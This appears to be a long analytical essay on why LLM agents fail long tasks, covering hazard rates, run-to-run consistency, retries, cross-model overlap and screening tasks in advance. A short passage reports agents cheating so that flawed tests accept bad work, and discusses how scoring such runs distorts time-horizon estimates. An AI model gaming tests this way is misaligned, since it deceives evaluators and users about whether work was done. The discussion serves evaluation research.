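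The combined figure is lower than either group's figure, so mixing the groups may produce part of the apparent rise. The comparison isn't exact, because only 13 of the 20 models had enough tasks with estimated times. Estimated times are much more common among the longest tasks, so the make-up of the suite changes with task length. Zhao shows that such a change can distort the result in either direction. In two invented examples with a true 1/k of 0.5, the method returned 0.70 and 0.32.

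Errors in the recorded human times could also be the cause. Random errors make 1/k look too large, which would hide a rising hazard rather than create a false one. Zhao has not established which of these explanations is right.

### A rising hazard or harder tasks?

Zhao's mathematical argument against inferring a falling hazard from the curve is strong, because it uses standard results and a simple simulation illustrates it. The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker. It comes from one unreviewed preprint by a single author, who states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.

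The result also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, including that runs of the same task are independent. Zhao looked for extra agreement within batches and found none, but in simulations the test detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Overturning the result for a leading model would take a correlation of at least 0.57 in the older release and 0.26 in the newer one. For the leading models in the older release, the test could not rule out a correlation that large. Comparing runs from different batches helps, unless a fault persists across batches.

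Zhao also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. In Zhao's model, risk grows smoothly with length, which is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that average difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Leaving out tasks under 8 minutes removes part of that range, and Zhao's result mostly survives. The results for four of the five older leading models and nine of the ten newer ones still point to a rise.

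Even if all of these assumptions held, k would not necessarily describe what happens during a task. METR's suite never includes the same task at two lengths, so Zhao has to compare short tasks with different, longer ones. We can interpret k as a hazard within a task only if we assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of an eight-hour task. Without this assumption, a k above 1 means only that risk grows faster than human time from one task to another. This could happen because an agent's mistakes compound as it works, or because eight-hour tasks contain harder problems than one-hour tasks.

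METR's way of choosing tasks makes the second explanation plausible. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post that draws on its author's experience at METR, says that a ten-hour task in the suite should not split easily into ten one-hour tasks, so ten short maths problems would not count as one long problem. Many of the long tasks require specialised knowledge of cryptography or machine learning, and they tend to need more judgement about design. The post argues that missing expertise probably doesn't explain much of the failure on METR's tasks, since models know these fields well, and suggests poor judgement and poor time management as other possible causes. It also cautions that the number of steps an agent takes may not be proportional to the time a human would need.

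So METR's data give no good reason to believe that an agent's risk of failing at any given moment falls as it works on a task, and it is still unknown whether that risk rises. In the newer release, when the analysis uses only timed tasks, the risk for most models could be constant within each task but differ between tasks.

### What nested versions of one task would show

Zhao suggests testing agents on nested versions of a task. An evaluator would take a two-hour task and create two shorter versions, one covering the first 30 minutes of human work and the other covering the first hour. Each version would need its own test of success, and the agent would attempt each one many times. Because the versions all come from the same task, differences between tasks could no longer be mistaken for a change in the hazard.

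If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of the 30-minute version, its success rates on the longer ones depend on k:

| Hazard within the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 90% | 66% | 19% |

Twenty runs of the two-hour version should produce about 13 successes if the hazard is constant and about 4 if k is 2. Distinguishing a constant hazard from a slightly rising one would take many more runs. An evaluator would also need nested versions of many tasks, because the hazard may rise in some and fall in others.

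A rising hazard could still have two causes. The agent's earlier work might be getting in its way, or the second hour of the task might simply be harder. To find out which, the evaluator could start some runs at the one-hour mark with a correct first half already in place, then compare them with runs where the agent completed the first hour successfully itself. If the agent does equally well on the second half in both, the difficulty probably comes from the material. If it does worse after its own first hour, something about its earlier work is getting in the way. Zhao proposes a related experiment, inserting errors on purpose to see whether the agent recovers or makes more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports step-by-step versions of this kind of test on very simple tasks, where the steps don't get harder and a growing error rate has to come from the run itself.

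## Why do some failures repeat while others come and go?

A failure tends to repeat when its cause exists before the run starts, in the model, the instructions, the time limit or the success test. It comes and goes when the cause arises during the run, such as an unlucky choice or a web page that has changed. A few runs can't always show which kind of failure it is, because a task with enough chances for a small mistake will fail nearly every time.

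### Causes that every run shares

The simplest cause of repeated failure is a missing skill or tool. An agent without network access can't complete a task that needs a download, however often it tries. An agent may also lack a working habit, such as repairing its own errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of a command-line agent trained on example runs of different lengths. On five tasks with eight attempts each, the version trained on the shortest examples passed 50% of its runs. The version whose examples could be up to four times as long passed 80%, and more of its successes came from repairing an error it had made. Five tasks is a very small sample, but only the training differed, so some of the first version's failures probably came from what it had not learned.

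Agents can also misread instructions in the same way each time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted the failures of agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models into seven categories. In one example, the agent is told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl but puts it in the matching one. In another, a user asks for a list of "churned users" without defining the term. The agent lists everyone who has not logged in for 30 days, although the organisation uses a different definition. If a model strongly favours one reading, it will choose that reading on most runs until someone rewrites the instruction. However, Wang and colleagues did not sort failures by whether they recur.

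A time limit that is too short also causes repeated failure, as with the GAIA questions that Mustahsan and colleagues cut off after two minutes. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes and found that extra time helped only if the agent had enough information about the task or a capable enough model. Information had a larger effect than either time or model size, so an agent that runs out of time may need better instructions more than a longer limit.

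### When the test is wrong

Sometimes the agent does the work correctly and the test rejects it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

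Consistent failure on those problems, as on the faulty τ-bench tasks, was therefore weak evidence that the agent lacked a skill. The cause of a failure matters when people use the benchmark to decide what work to give an agent. A failure caused by a bad test may disappear in real use, where a person can accept any fix that works, but one caused by a missing skill will not.

A flawed test can pass some correct runs and fail others. If a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, only runs that happen to choose that name pass, so an agent that does the task correctly every time appears to fail at random. A model that saw the original fix in training might pass every time. The audit's 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, and looking at failures is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work.

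When an agent cheats and the tests accept its bad work, evaluators have to decide how to score those runs. The table shows two imaginary tasks with six runs each.

| What happened | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs left out | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest successes, 1 honest failure, 3 cheating runs | 2 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 6 cheating runs | 0 of 6 | No result | 6 of 6 |

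The scoring rule alone determines whether the second task counts as a consistent failure, a consistent success or missing data. In June 2026, the same choice of rule changed METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270. Leaving out the cheating runs overstates the success rate of an agent that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are the ones that were going well. Counting cheating runs as failures is better for someone who needs the work done, though it may understate what the agent could do if prevented from cheating.

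### Causes that arise during a run

Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same task can diverge at any token. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, but Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever they could and outcomes still varied.

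Most random draws don't affect the outcome, and those that do are often early choices, such as whether to repair a program or rewrite it. Suppose an agent chooses to repair on 60% of runs and rewrite on 40%, and that repairing works 90% of the time but rewriting only 10%. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. The task looks close to a coin flip, but the outcome is nearly settled once the agent has chosen. A fresh run helps because it lets the agent choose again, while more time on a failing run may not help.

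An early choice like this probably isn't visible when the agent makes it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a failure predictor whose reported accuracy came from comparing runs of different tasks. Early in a run, it was barely better than chance at telling which runs of the same task would fail. It could mostly recognise hard tasks, not runs in which the agent had made a bad choice.

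The environment can also change between runs. Khanal and colleagues started each run in a fresh copy of the task's files, but their web research tasks used live search, so the agent could find different pages in different runs. They allowed for this by accepting a range of answers. Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which a simulated robot's gripper sometimes drops a block at random. The agent doesn't check where the block is and carries on as if it were still holding it. Failures like this require both a random event (the drop) and a weakness that the agent brings to every run (not checking).

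### What happens after the first mistake

Small mistakes would make outcomes vary even if each step were independent of the last. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. A real agent's chance of success is higher if it can recover from errors and lower if one error leads to others.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, tested how well models execute a simple task over many turns. Models received a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so models could fail only in execution. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less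 than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues then edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Bigger models did better with long error-free histories, but not with histories containing their own mistakes. But models trained to reason before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because these models work through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. In a separate test with all the additions in a single turn, GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432.

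*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed the 400 records in a ledger one at a time. It had to keep count of the records, add two numbers and flag any record it had seen before. Across 20 ledgers, it never lost count in 8,000 steps, but its rate of first errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second.

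The hazard appears to rise, partly because some of the later steps were harder. Records that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps could only occur late in the ledger, and the model often missed them. When a record reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. However, it wrongly flagged new records as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second.

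In the counter test, a single error could affect the rest of a run. When Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers, the model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 ledgers. When each later message also stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count at some point in every ledger, which it never did without the text. These results come from one small model and a trivial counter, and Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that a model that reasons first might do better.

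Evidence from realistic tasks supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels each step of an agent's work as right or wrong. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. When nothing had visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

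The software error rate rises from 3.0% after a correct step to 40.4% after a wrong one, but this does not prove that errors cause more errors. If an agent got 45% of steps wrong on a tenth of its tasks and 0.5% wrong on the rest, with steps independent within each task, the next step would be wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one. This would happen because wrong steps would mostly come from the hard tasks. The mixture is artificial, but it closely reproduces the software figures. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a causal effect, because they inserted the errors themselves and kept the task the same.

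### How small errors become a consistent failure

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and a 0.1% chance of completing a 690-step task. Six runs of the longer task will almost certainly all fail. An agent that lacks a necessary skill would have the same record, but this agent can do every step and fails at a random point in each run.

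Someone could deal with accumulated errors, though, by splitting the longer task into ten parts, checking each one and repeating any that failed. Each part would need two attempts on average, so the whole task would take about 20 attempts. That would not help an agent that lacks a skill, which would get stuck at the same part every time. It is therefore useful to check where the runs fail, since six failures at the same point suggest a shared cause, while six at scattered points suggest accumulated errors.

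How quickly errors accumulate also depends on the kind of work. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested models on simple, repetitive tasks ranging from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. As the tasks got longer, the overall accuracy of the best model, from DeepSeek, fell from 91% to 55%. At the longest setting, it was 96% accurate on arithmetic but only 26% accurate at rearranging tables. When models failed at sorting, they had often sorted the wrong list correctly. Two tasks of equal length can therefore have very different success rates, even when both involve only easy steps.

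### The "Hot Mess" paper

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a varying part, called variance. For safety reasons, they want to know whether a very capable AI system that goes wrong will consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave erratically. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

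The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, safety questions and SWE-bench Verified, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also split each question's samples at the median length. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

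As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where incoherence stayed the same or rose. When Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm, bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger.

Error-incoherence is not the same as inconsistency between runs. For a task with one pass-or-fail test, the error rate is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the average variance by the average error, and writing m for the average success rate as before, gives

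error-incoherence = E[p(1 − p)] / (1 − m) = m(1 − ICC)

If two models have the same ICC, the more successful one's errors are more incoherent. On the hardest GAIA questions, the formula gives an incoherence of 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 has twice the ICC. So a finding that larger models are more incoherent doesn't show that their results have become less repeatable. A higher success rate can't explain the finding on longer reasoning, though, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer.

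The formula is exact only for a single pass-or-fail test, and the paper mostly uses finer units. On SWE-bench Verified, it scores each of a problem's tests separately. Suppose a problem has two tests, and half the runs pass only the first while the other half pass only the second. No run solves the problem, so it is a consistent failure in the sense used here, but by the paper's measure half of the error is variance. Similarly, a model that picks a different wrong answer to a multiple-choice question each time has a p of 0, but its error still varies. Hägele and colleagues also assume that the answer keys are right, so a flawed test that rejects every correct fix adds to the model's bias.

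Critics mostly objected to the paper's language and conclusions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper slides between its technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. By the technical definition, a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the paper, accepting that the relationship between incoherence and model size is complex but considering the link with task length extremely robust.

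*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what that link means. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would make longer answers vary more whichever model wrote them. Splitting the samples at the median doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the varying part mixes failures with different causes and remedies. Any measure based only on outcomes, including the ICC, has the same problem, because an unlucky early choice and a slow accumulation of errors can give a task the same p.

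### What counts as the same task?

For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each set. If a model fails a question whenever the prompt contains one particular set, their method counts the failure as variance, though it would be systematic if each prompt counted as its own task.

The same problem arises with paraphrases, which Rabanser and colleagues scored separately. Suppose two jobs each have four wordings, and the agent always gets the same result on a given wording.

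| Job | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Success rate over all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | 0.75 |
| B | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | 0.25 |

If each job is one task and every run uses a random wording, p is 0.75 for job A and 0.25 for job B. The average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance between tasks is 0.0625, which makes the ICC 0.25, and failures look mostly random. If each wording is a separate task, there are eight tasks, each with a p of 0 or 1, and the ICC is 1. The agent and its results are the same in both cases. Differences between wordings account for 0.1875 of the variance, which counts as randomness under the first definition of a task and as task heterogeneity under the second.

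Differences between code repositories have the same effect. An agent that updates a software library might always succeed in seven repositories and always fail in three. A company that counts "update the library" as one task will see a 70% success rate and failures that look random. If it records results for each repository, it will see that the same three fail every time.

In a later experiment with Serval's ledgers, which put irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count within 200 steps on 15 of 20 ledgers. If we treat keeping count on all 20 as one task, the model succeeds 25% of the time. But the temperature was zero, and in separate checks, replaying a ledger changed the number of errors by at most one. If replays are equally stable with the added text, nearly every ledger is its own task with a success probability close to 0 or 1.

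Run-to-run randomness comes from whatever the evaluator leaves free to vary. If an evaluator fixed the wording, the files, the hardware and every random draw, the result would be the same each time, and the ICC would be 1 for any agent.

The right definition therefore depends on what will vary in use. METR's fixed tasks suit someone who plans to rerun a saved prompt on unchanged files. Someone who rewrites the request or changes the agent between attempts is drawing from a wider set of tasks. If wording matters, the ICC of about 0.7 estimated for GPT-5 would be lower for someone who rewrites the request, because some failures that repeat under one wording would disappear under another.

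## What do retries gain under each reading?

Suppose a developer gives an agent up to five attempts at each task and stops at the first success. The share of tasks completed is then pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds. The table shows pass@5 for the three imaginary populations of tasks, all of which have a 50% success rate for single runs.

| Population | pass@5 | Runs used per task | Extra runs per extra success |
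|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% | 1.9 | 2 |
| All fixed | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 50% | 3.0 | No extra successes |
| Mixed | 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.97 + 1/3 × 0 = 66% | 2.6 | 10.5 |

The last column compares five permitted attempts with one. If failures are random, each additional success takes two extra runs. In the mixed population, it takes more than ten, because most of the extra runs go to tasks the agent can never do. The all-fixed agent uses an average of two extra runs per task and completes no additional tasks.

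### The odds after a failure

In the all-random population, the next run has a 50% chance of success no matter how many times the agent has already failed the task. In the mixed population, that chance falls with each failure. Take 1,200 of its tasks, with 400 each at p = 1, p = 0.5 and p = 0. The first run fails on 600 of them, including all 400 impossible tasks and 200 of those at p = 0.5. A second run succeeds on 100 of those 600, or 17%. A third run succeeds on 50 of the remaining 500, or 10%, and a fourth on 25 of the remaining 450, or 6%.

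If p follows a beta distribution, the earlier formula for a task's expected p gives the chance that the next run succeeds after n failures and no successes:

a/(a + b + n)

The beta density at p is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and a task with that p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Their product is proportional to another beta density, with parameters a and b + n. The mean of this new distribution is the formula above, so each failure adds 1 to the denominator. The beta distribution with a = b = 0.25 has the same mean and intraclass correlation (ICC) as the mixed population and gives exactly the same results for the first two retries.

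| Failures so far | All random | Mixed | Beta, a = b = 0.25 | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.05% | 2.4% | 0% |

The two middle columns diverge later because only the mixed population contains impossible tasks. After ten failures, a task from the mixed population is almost certainly impossible. Under the beta distribution, it is probably just very hard, and the next run will succeed on about one in 40 such tasks.

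The first retry doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution at all. The share of tasks on which one run fails and the next succeeds is E[p(1 − p)], which equals m(1 − m)(1 − ICC), where m is the average success rate. Dividing by the share that fail the first run, 1 − m, gives

chance of success after one failure = m(1 − ICC)

GPT-5 completes about half of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours on the first try. With an ICC of about 0.7, the chance that a second run succeeds after the first fails is about 15%, so a developer who sees GPT-5 fail one of these tasks should expect a second run to fail too. For a single pass-or-fail test, this chance is the same quantity that Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence.

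Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a set of operations research problems three times each, and their results show how much the gain from retries can vary within one benchmark. The middle column is calculated from their counts.

| Difficulty | Success on one run | Success after one failure | At least one success in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.6% | 19% | 56.3% |
| Medium | 28.5% | 14% | 43.9% |
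| Hard | 13.7% | 11% | 32.4% |

A failed attempt halves the odds that the next one succeeds on easy and medium problems, but hardly changes them on hard ones. So three attempts more than double the success rate on hard problems but raise it by less than half on easy ones. There are only 34 hard problems, so the difference could partly be luck. Still, a low success rate alone is not a reason to give up after one failure.

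### Why success follows a power law

Under the beta distribution, the chance of success never reaches zero, so more attempts always help a little. To test how far this goes, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. They also gave a coding agent up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bugs and requests from real software projects. The agent, which used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt.

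This is a large gain, but random failure would have produced a much larger one. If the agent had a 15.9% chance on every issue, it would have solved 58% of them within five attempts, but it actually solved 29.6%. The difference is even greater for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000, whereas an equal chance on every problem would have given about 86%.

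Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the success rate often follows a power law in the number of attempts. When most tasks are already solved, this means that multiplying the number of attempts by a given factor always divides the share of unsolved tasks by the same amount. This is odd because the chance that any single task stays unsolved falls exponentially. A task with success probability p stays unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k.

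Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy. After k attempts, the agent has solved nearly all the tasks whose p is well above 1/k and almost none of those whose p is well below it. The unsolved tasks are therefore roughly those with p below 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), the share of tasks below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)^a, and so

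unsolved share ≈ constant × k^(−a)

At large k, the few tasks with a very small p determine the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a concentration of very small p values is enough to produce a power law and, under mild conditions, is also necessary for one. They also checked the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law.

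For a beta distribution, the exponent is its parameter a. When a is 0.25, halving the unsolved share takes 16 times as many attempts. A beta distribution with a = 0.125 and b = 0.66 matches the coding agent's success rates for one and five attempts, and it predicts 56.5% for 250 attempts, close to the actual 56%. With that exponent, halving the unsolved share again would take about 256 times as many attempts, or 64,000 per issue. The curve may not continue that far, because we can't tell from the data whether the remaining issues have a tiny p or a p of zero. If p is zero for some of them, the success rate levels off, as it does at two thirds in the mixed population.

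Retries look more promising on mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gets 27% of its answers right on the same set of 128 problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses the model's success rate on each problem to calculate 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Brown and colleagues found that 100 attempts solved 83% and 10,000 solved all but two, so the model could solve nearly all of those 44 problems, but very rarely. However, a model can sometimes guess a short numerical answer, while guessing a working program is much harder. No Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

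The best recent evidence on long series of attempts by agents comes from Nguyen's small coding agent. In its original eight runs, the agent solved 35% of the 128 tasks at least once. Eight more runs by two modified versions raised that share to 41%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. A beta distribution fitted to the original runs predicts that eight more runs of the unmodified agent would have added five or six.

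### Recognising a success

All of these gains depend on someone or something recognising a correct answer. When Brown and colleagues chose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best result was only about 41%, even with 10,000 attempts. A checker that passes some wrong answers causes a further problem. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first answer that passes. On a task the agent always gets wrong, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 65% for ten. In the mixed population, going from one attempt to five raises the share of tasks with a correct accepted answer from 50% to 63%, but also raises the share with a wrong one from 5% to 17%. From the fourth attempt onwards, a new pass is more likely to be wrong than right. In the all-random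 population, 10 out of 11 passes are right at every attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same problem on short programming exercises whose tests miss some bugs. With a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves were free. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that false passes were more common on harder sets of problems and that more attempts did not get rid of them.

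### Repeating a run or changing something

Running the same agent again doesn't change p. Changing the model, tools, instructions or information does, so only this kind of retry can help when p is zero. The right change depends on why the run failed.

Small changes to an agent may help no more than rerunning it unchanged. Nguyen's modified versions solved seven more tasks, compared with the five or six expected from running the original again. Nguyen also tried nine variants on another 48 tasks, changing the prompt, the way the agent edits files or the steps it follows. The original agent had failed 34 of these tasks in all six of its runs. In 18 runs at each of these 34 tasks, the variants solved six, while the same beta distribution predicts four or five from rerunning the original agent.

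A larger model helped much more. In one of Nguyen's early experiments, three versions of the small agent each solved 5 of 24 tasks, and together they solved 6. Two agents built on a larger model from the same family had solved 16 and 19 of the same tasks. Each agent tried each task only once, but luck could hardly explain a difference that large.

Changing the instructions can make an agent pass some tasks it had failed and fail others it had passed. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 written guides to operations research methods. It solved 42 of the 107 problems without guides and 38 with a general set. Guides written by human experts raised the share of hard problems with a valid plan from 24% to 35%, but more problems went from pass to fail than from fail to pass.

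Each set of guides had only one full run, so many of these changes may be chance. Across DeepSeek-V4-Pro's three identical runs, the results of any two differed on 22 problems on average. The comparison also treats the guides as a replacement for the original instructions. A developer who adds them only after a failure doesn't risk spoiling a success. Guides that lower the average success rate could therefore still be a good second attempt, if they rescue more failures than a plain repeat would. To test this, an evaluator would have to rerun half of the failed tasks unchanged and the other half with the guides.

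### Do different models fail the same tasks?

A second model is useful after a failure only if it can do the tasks that the first one can't. You can't tell much about this from its average success rate. Suppose model A has the success rates of the mixed population, and models B and C both succeed 40% of the time on average.

| Model | Tasks where A has p = 1 | Tasks where A has p = 0.5 | Tasks where A has p = 0 | Average | Success after A has failed twice |
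|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 40% | 6% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |

After A has failed twice, four fifths of the remaining tasks are ones it can never do. Model B can't do them either, so running A again is better than switching to B. Model C is weaker than A overall but four times as likely to succeed on the remaining tasks.

Iyengar gives a general condition for this. Suppose a developer plans N attempts with model A and considers giving a small share of them to model B. The switch raises the share of tasks solved if and only if

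E[w log(1 − p_B)] < E[w log(1 − p_A)], where w = (1 − p_A)^N

The weight w is the chance that A fails a task N times in a row, so the tasks that A keeps failing count most. Since log(1 − p) becomes more negative as p rises, the condition requires B to be better than A on those tasks.

In practice, models mostly resemble B. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B on the 128 mathematics problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the problems both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, splitting the attempts between them would solve about 5 percentage points more of the problems, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Other pairs of models overlapped to a similar degree on mathematics and programming, and assuming unrelated failures overstated the gain by up to about 7 points. These were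 small models from 2024 that gave single answers, so the figures may not apply to today's agents.

Nguyen's comparison of two model sizes does use agents, and it supports the same conclusion. On 26 tasks, agents built on the larger model made four runs at each task and solved 11 at least once. The small agent made six runs at each and solved 5, all of which the larger model also solved. Adding the small agent would therefore not have solved any of the tasks the larger model failed. It also saved little time, running for 496 seconds per success against the larger model's 589. Nguyen cautions that the two groups ran on different machines and with different set-ups.

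Some failures are specific to one model, and Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data allows for them. Switching to an equally strong model can fix only these failures. If a task is hard for every model, the developer needs a stronger model or a person.

Different systems often fail on the same issues in SWE-bench Verified. Iyengar compared the results of 175 systems on its 500 issues and found that 26 were solved by none of the systems and 67 by fewer than 5% of them. If each system independently had even a 10% chance of solving each issue, the expected number that none of them solved would be practically zero. Many of the systems probably use the same few underlying models, which would make their failures more alike. Some of the 26 issues may also have faulty tests, like those OpenAI found in its audit of the benchmark, and switching models would not help with those.

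## Can tasks the agent will fail be screened out in advance?

Retrying or changing models wastes money on a task that no available agent can do, so it would be better to give that task to a person from the start. Screening means deciding before any run whether a task goes to the agent or to a person. Unlike retrying, it works best when the agent fails on the same tasks every time. If every task has the same success probability p, screening has no basis for choosing between them, but if every p is 0 or 1, the right choices remove every failure.

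### The most that screening can gain

Imagine a screen that uses the exact p of every task and accepts the tasks where p is highest.

| Population | Share of tasks accepted | Success rate on accepted tasks | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | Any | 50% | 0.5 |
| All fixed | 1/2 | 100% | 1 |
| Mixed | 1/3 | 100% | 0.94 |
| Mixed | 2/3 | 75% | 0.94 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a screen ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

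In the mixed population, a third of the successes and a third of the failures come from tasks with p = 0.5. If a random success is paired with a random failure, both come from these tasks in one pair out of nine. Even a perfect screen does no better than chance at identifying the success in those pairs, so it gets half of them wrong. The ceiling on the share of all pairs it gets right is therefore 1 − 1/18, or 0.94.

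The same reasoning works for any population. Draw two tasks at random and run each once. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 2m(1 − m) on average, where m is the average success rate. If the two tasks have success probabilities p and q, with p the higher, the success is more likely to fall on the first by p(1 − q) − q(1 − p), which is p − q. Writing D for the average difference between two tasks gives

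highest AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m))

For GPT-5 on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, this ceiling is about 0.96 under the beta distribution fitted earlier. Almost all of the failures on these tasks would be predictable if p were known. Nobody knows p, so a screen has to estimate it from information available before the run.

### Screening by human time

The 80% horizon works as a simple screen. A manager who gives GPT-5 only tasks shorter than 25 minutes can expect a success rate above 80%. But this rule excludes every two-hour task, including the roughly one-third that GPT-5 would complete every time.

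The formula above also gives the AUROC of a screen based on human time if the success curve's prediction replaces p. For tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5's predicted success rate falls only from 58% to 44%, and the AUROC is 0.55. For tasks spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours, the AUROC is 0.86. Screening by human time can therefore rule out jobs that are far too long for the agent, but it hardly helps with jobs near the 50% horizon. Like the intraclass correlation (ICC), AUROC depends on the set of tasks, so a high figure from a varied benchmark may not hold for a company whose jobs are all about the same length.

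The time a task takes humans also predicts AI success less well outside METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that it was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### What the task looks like

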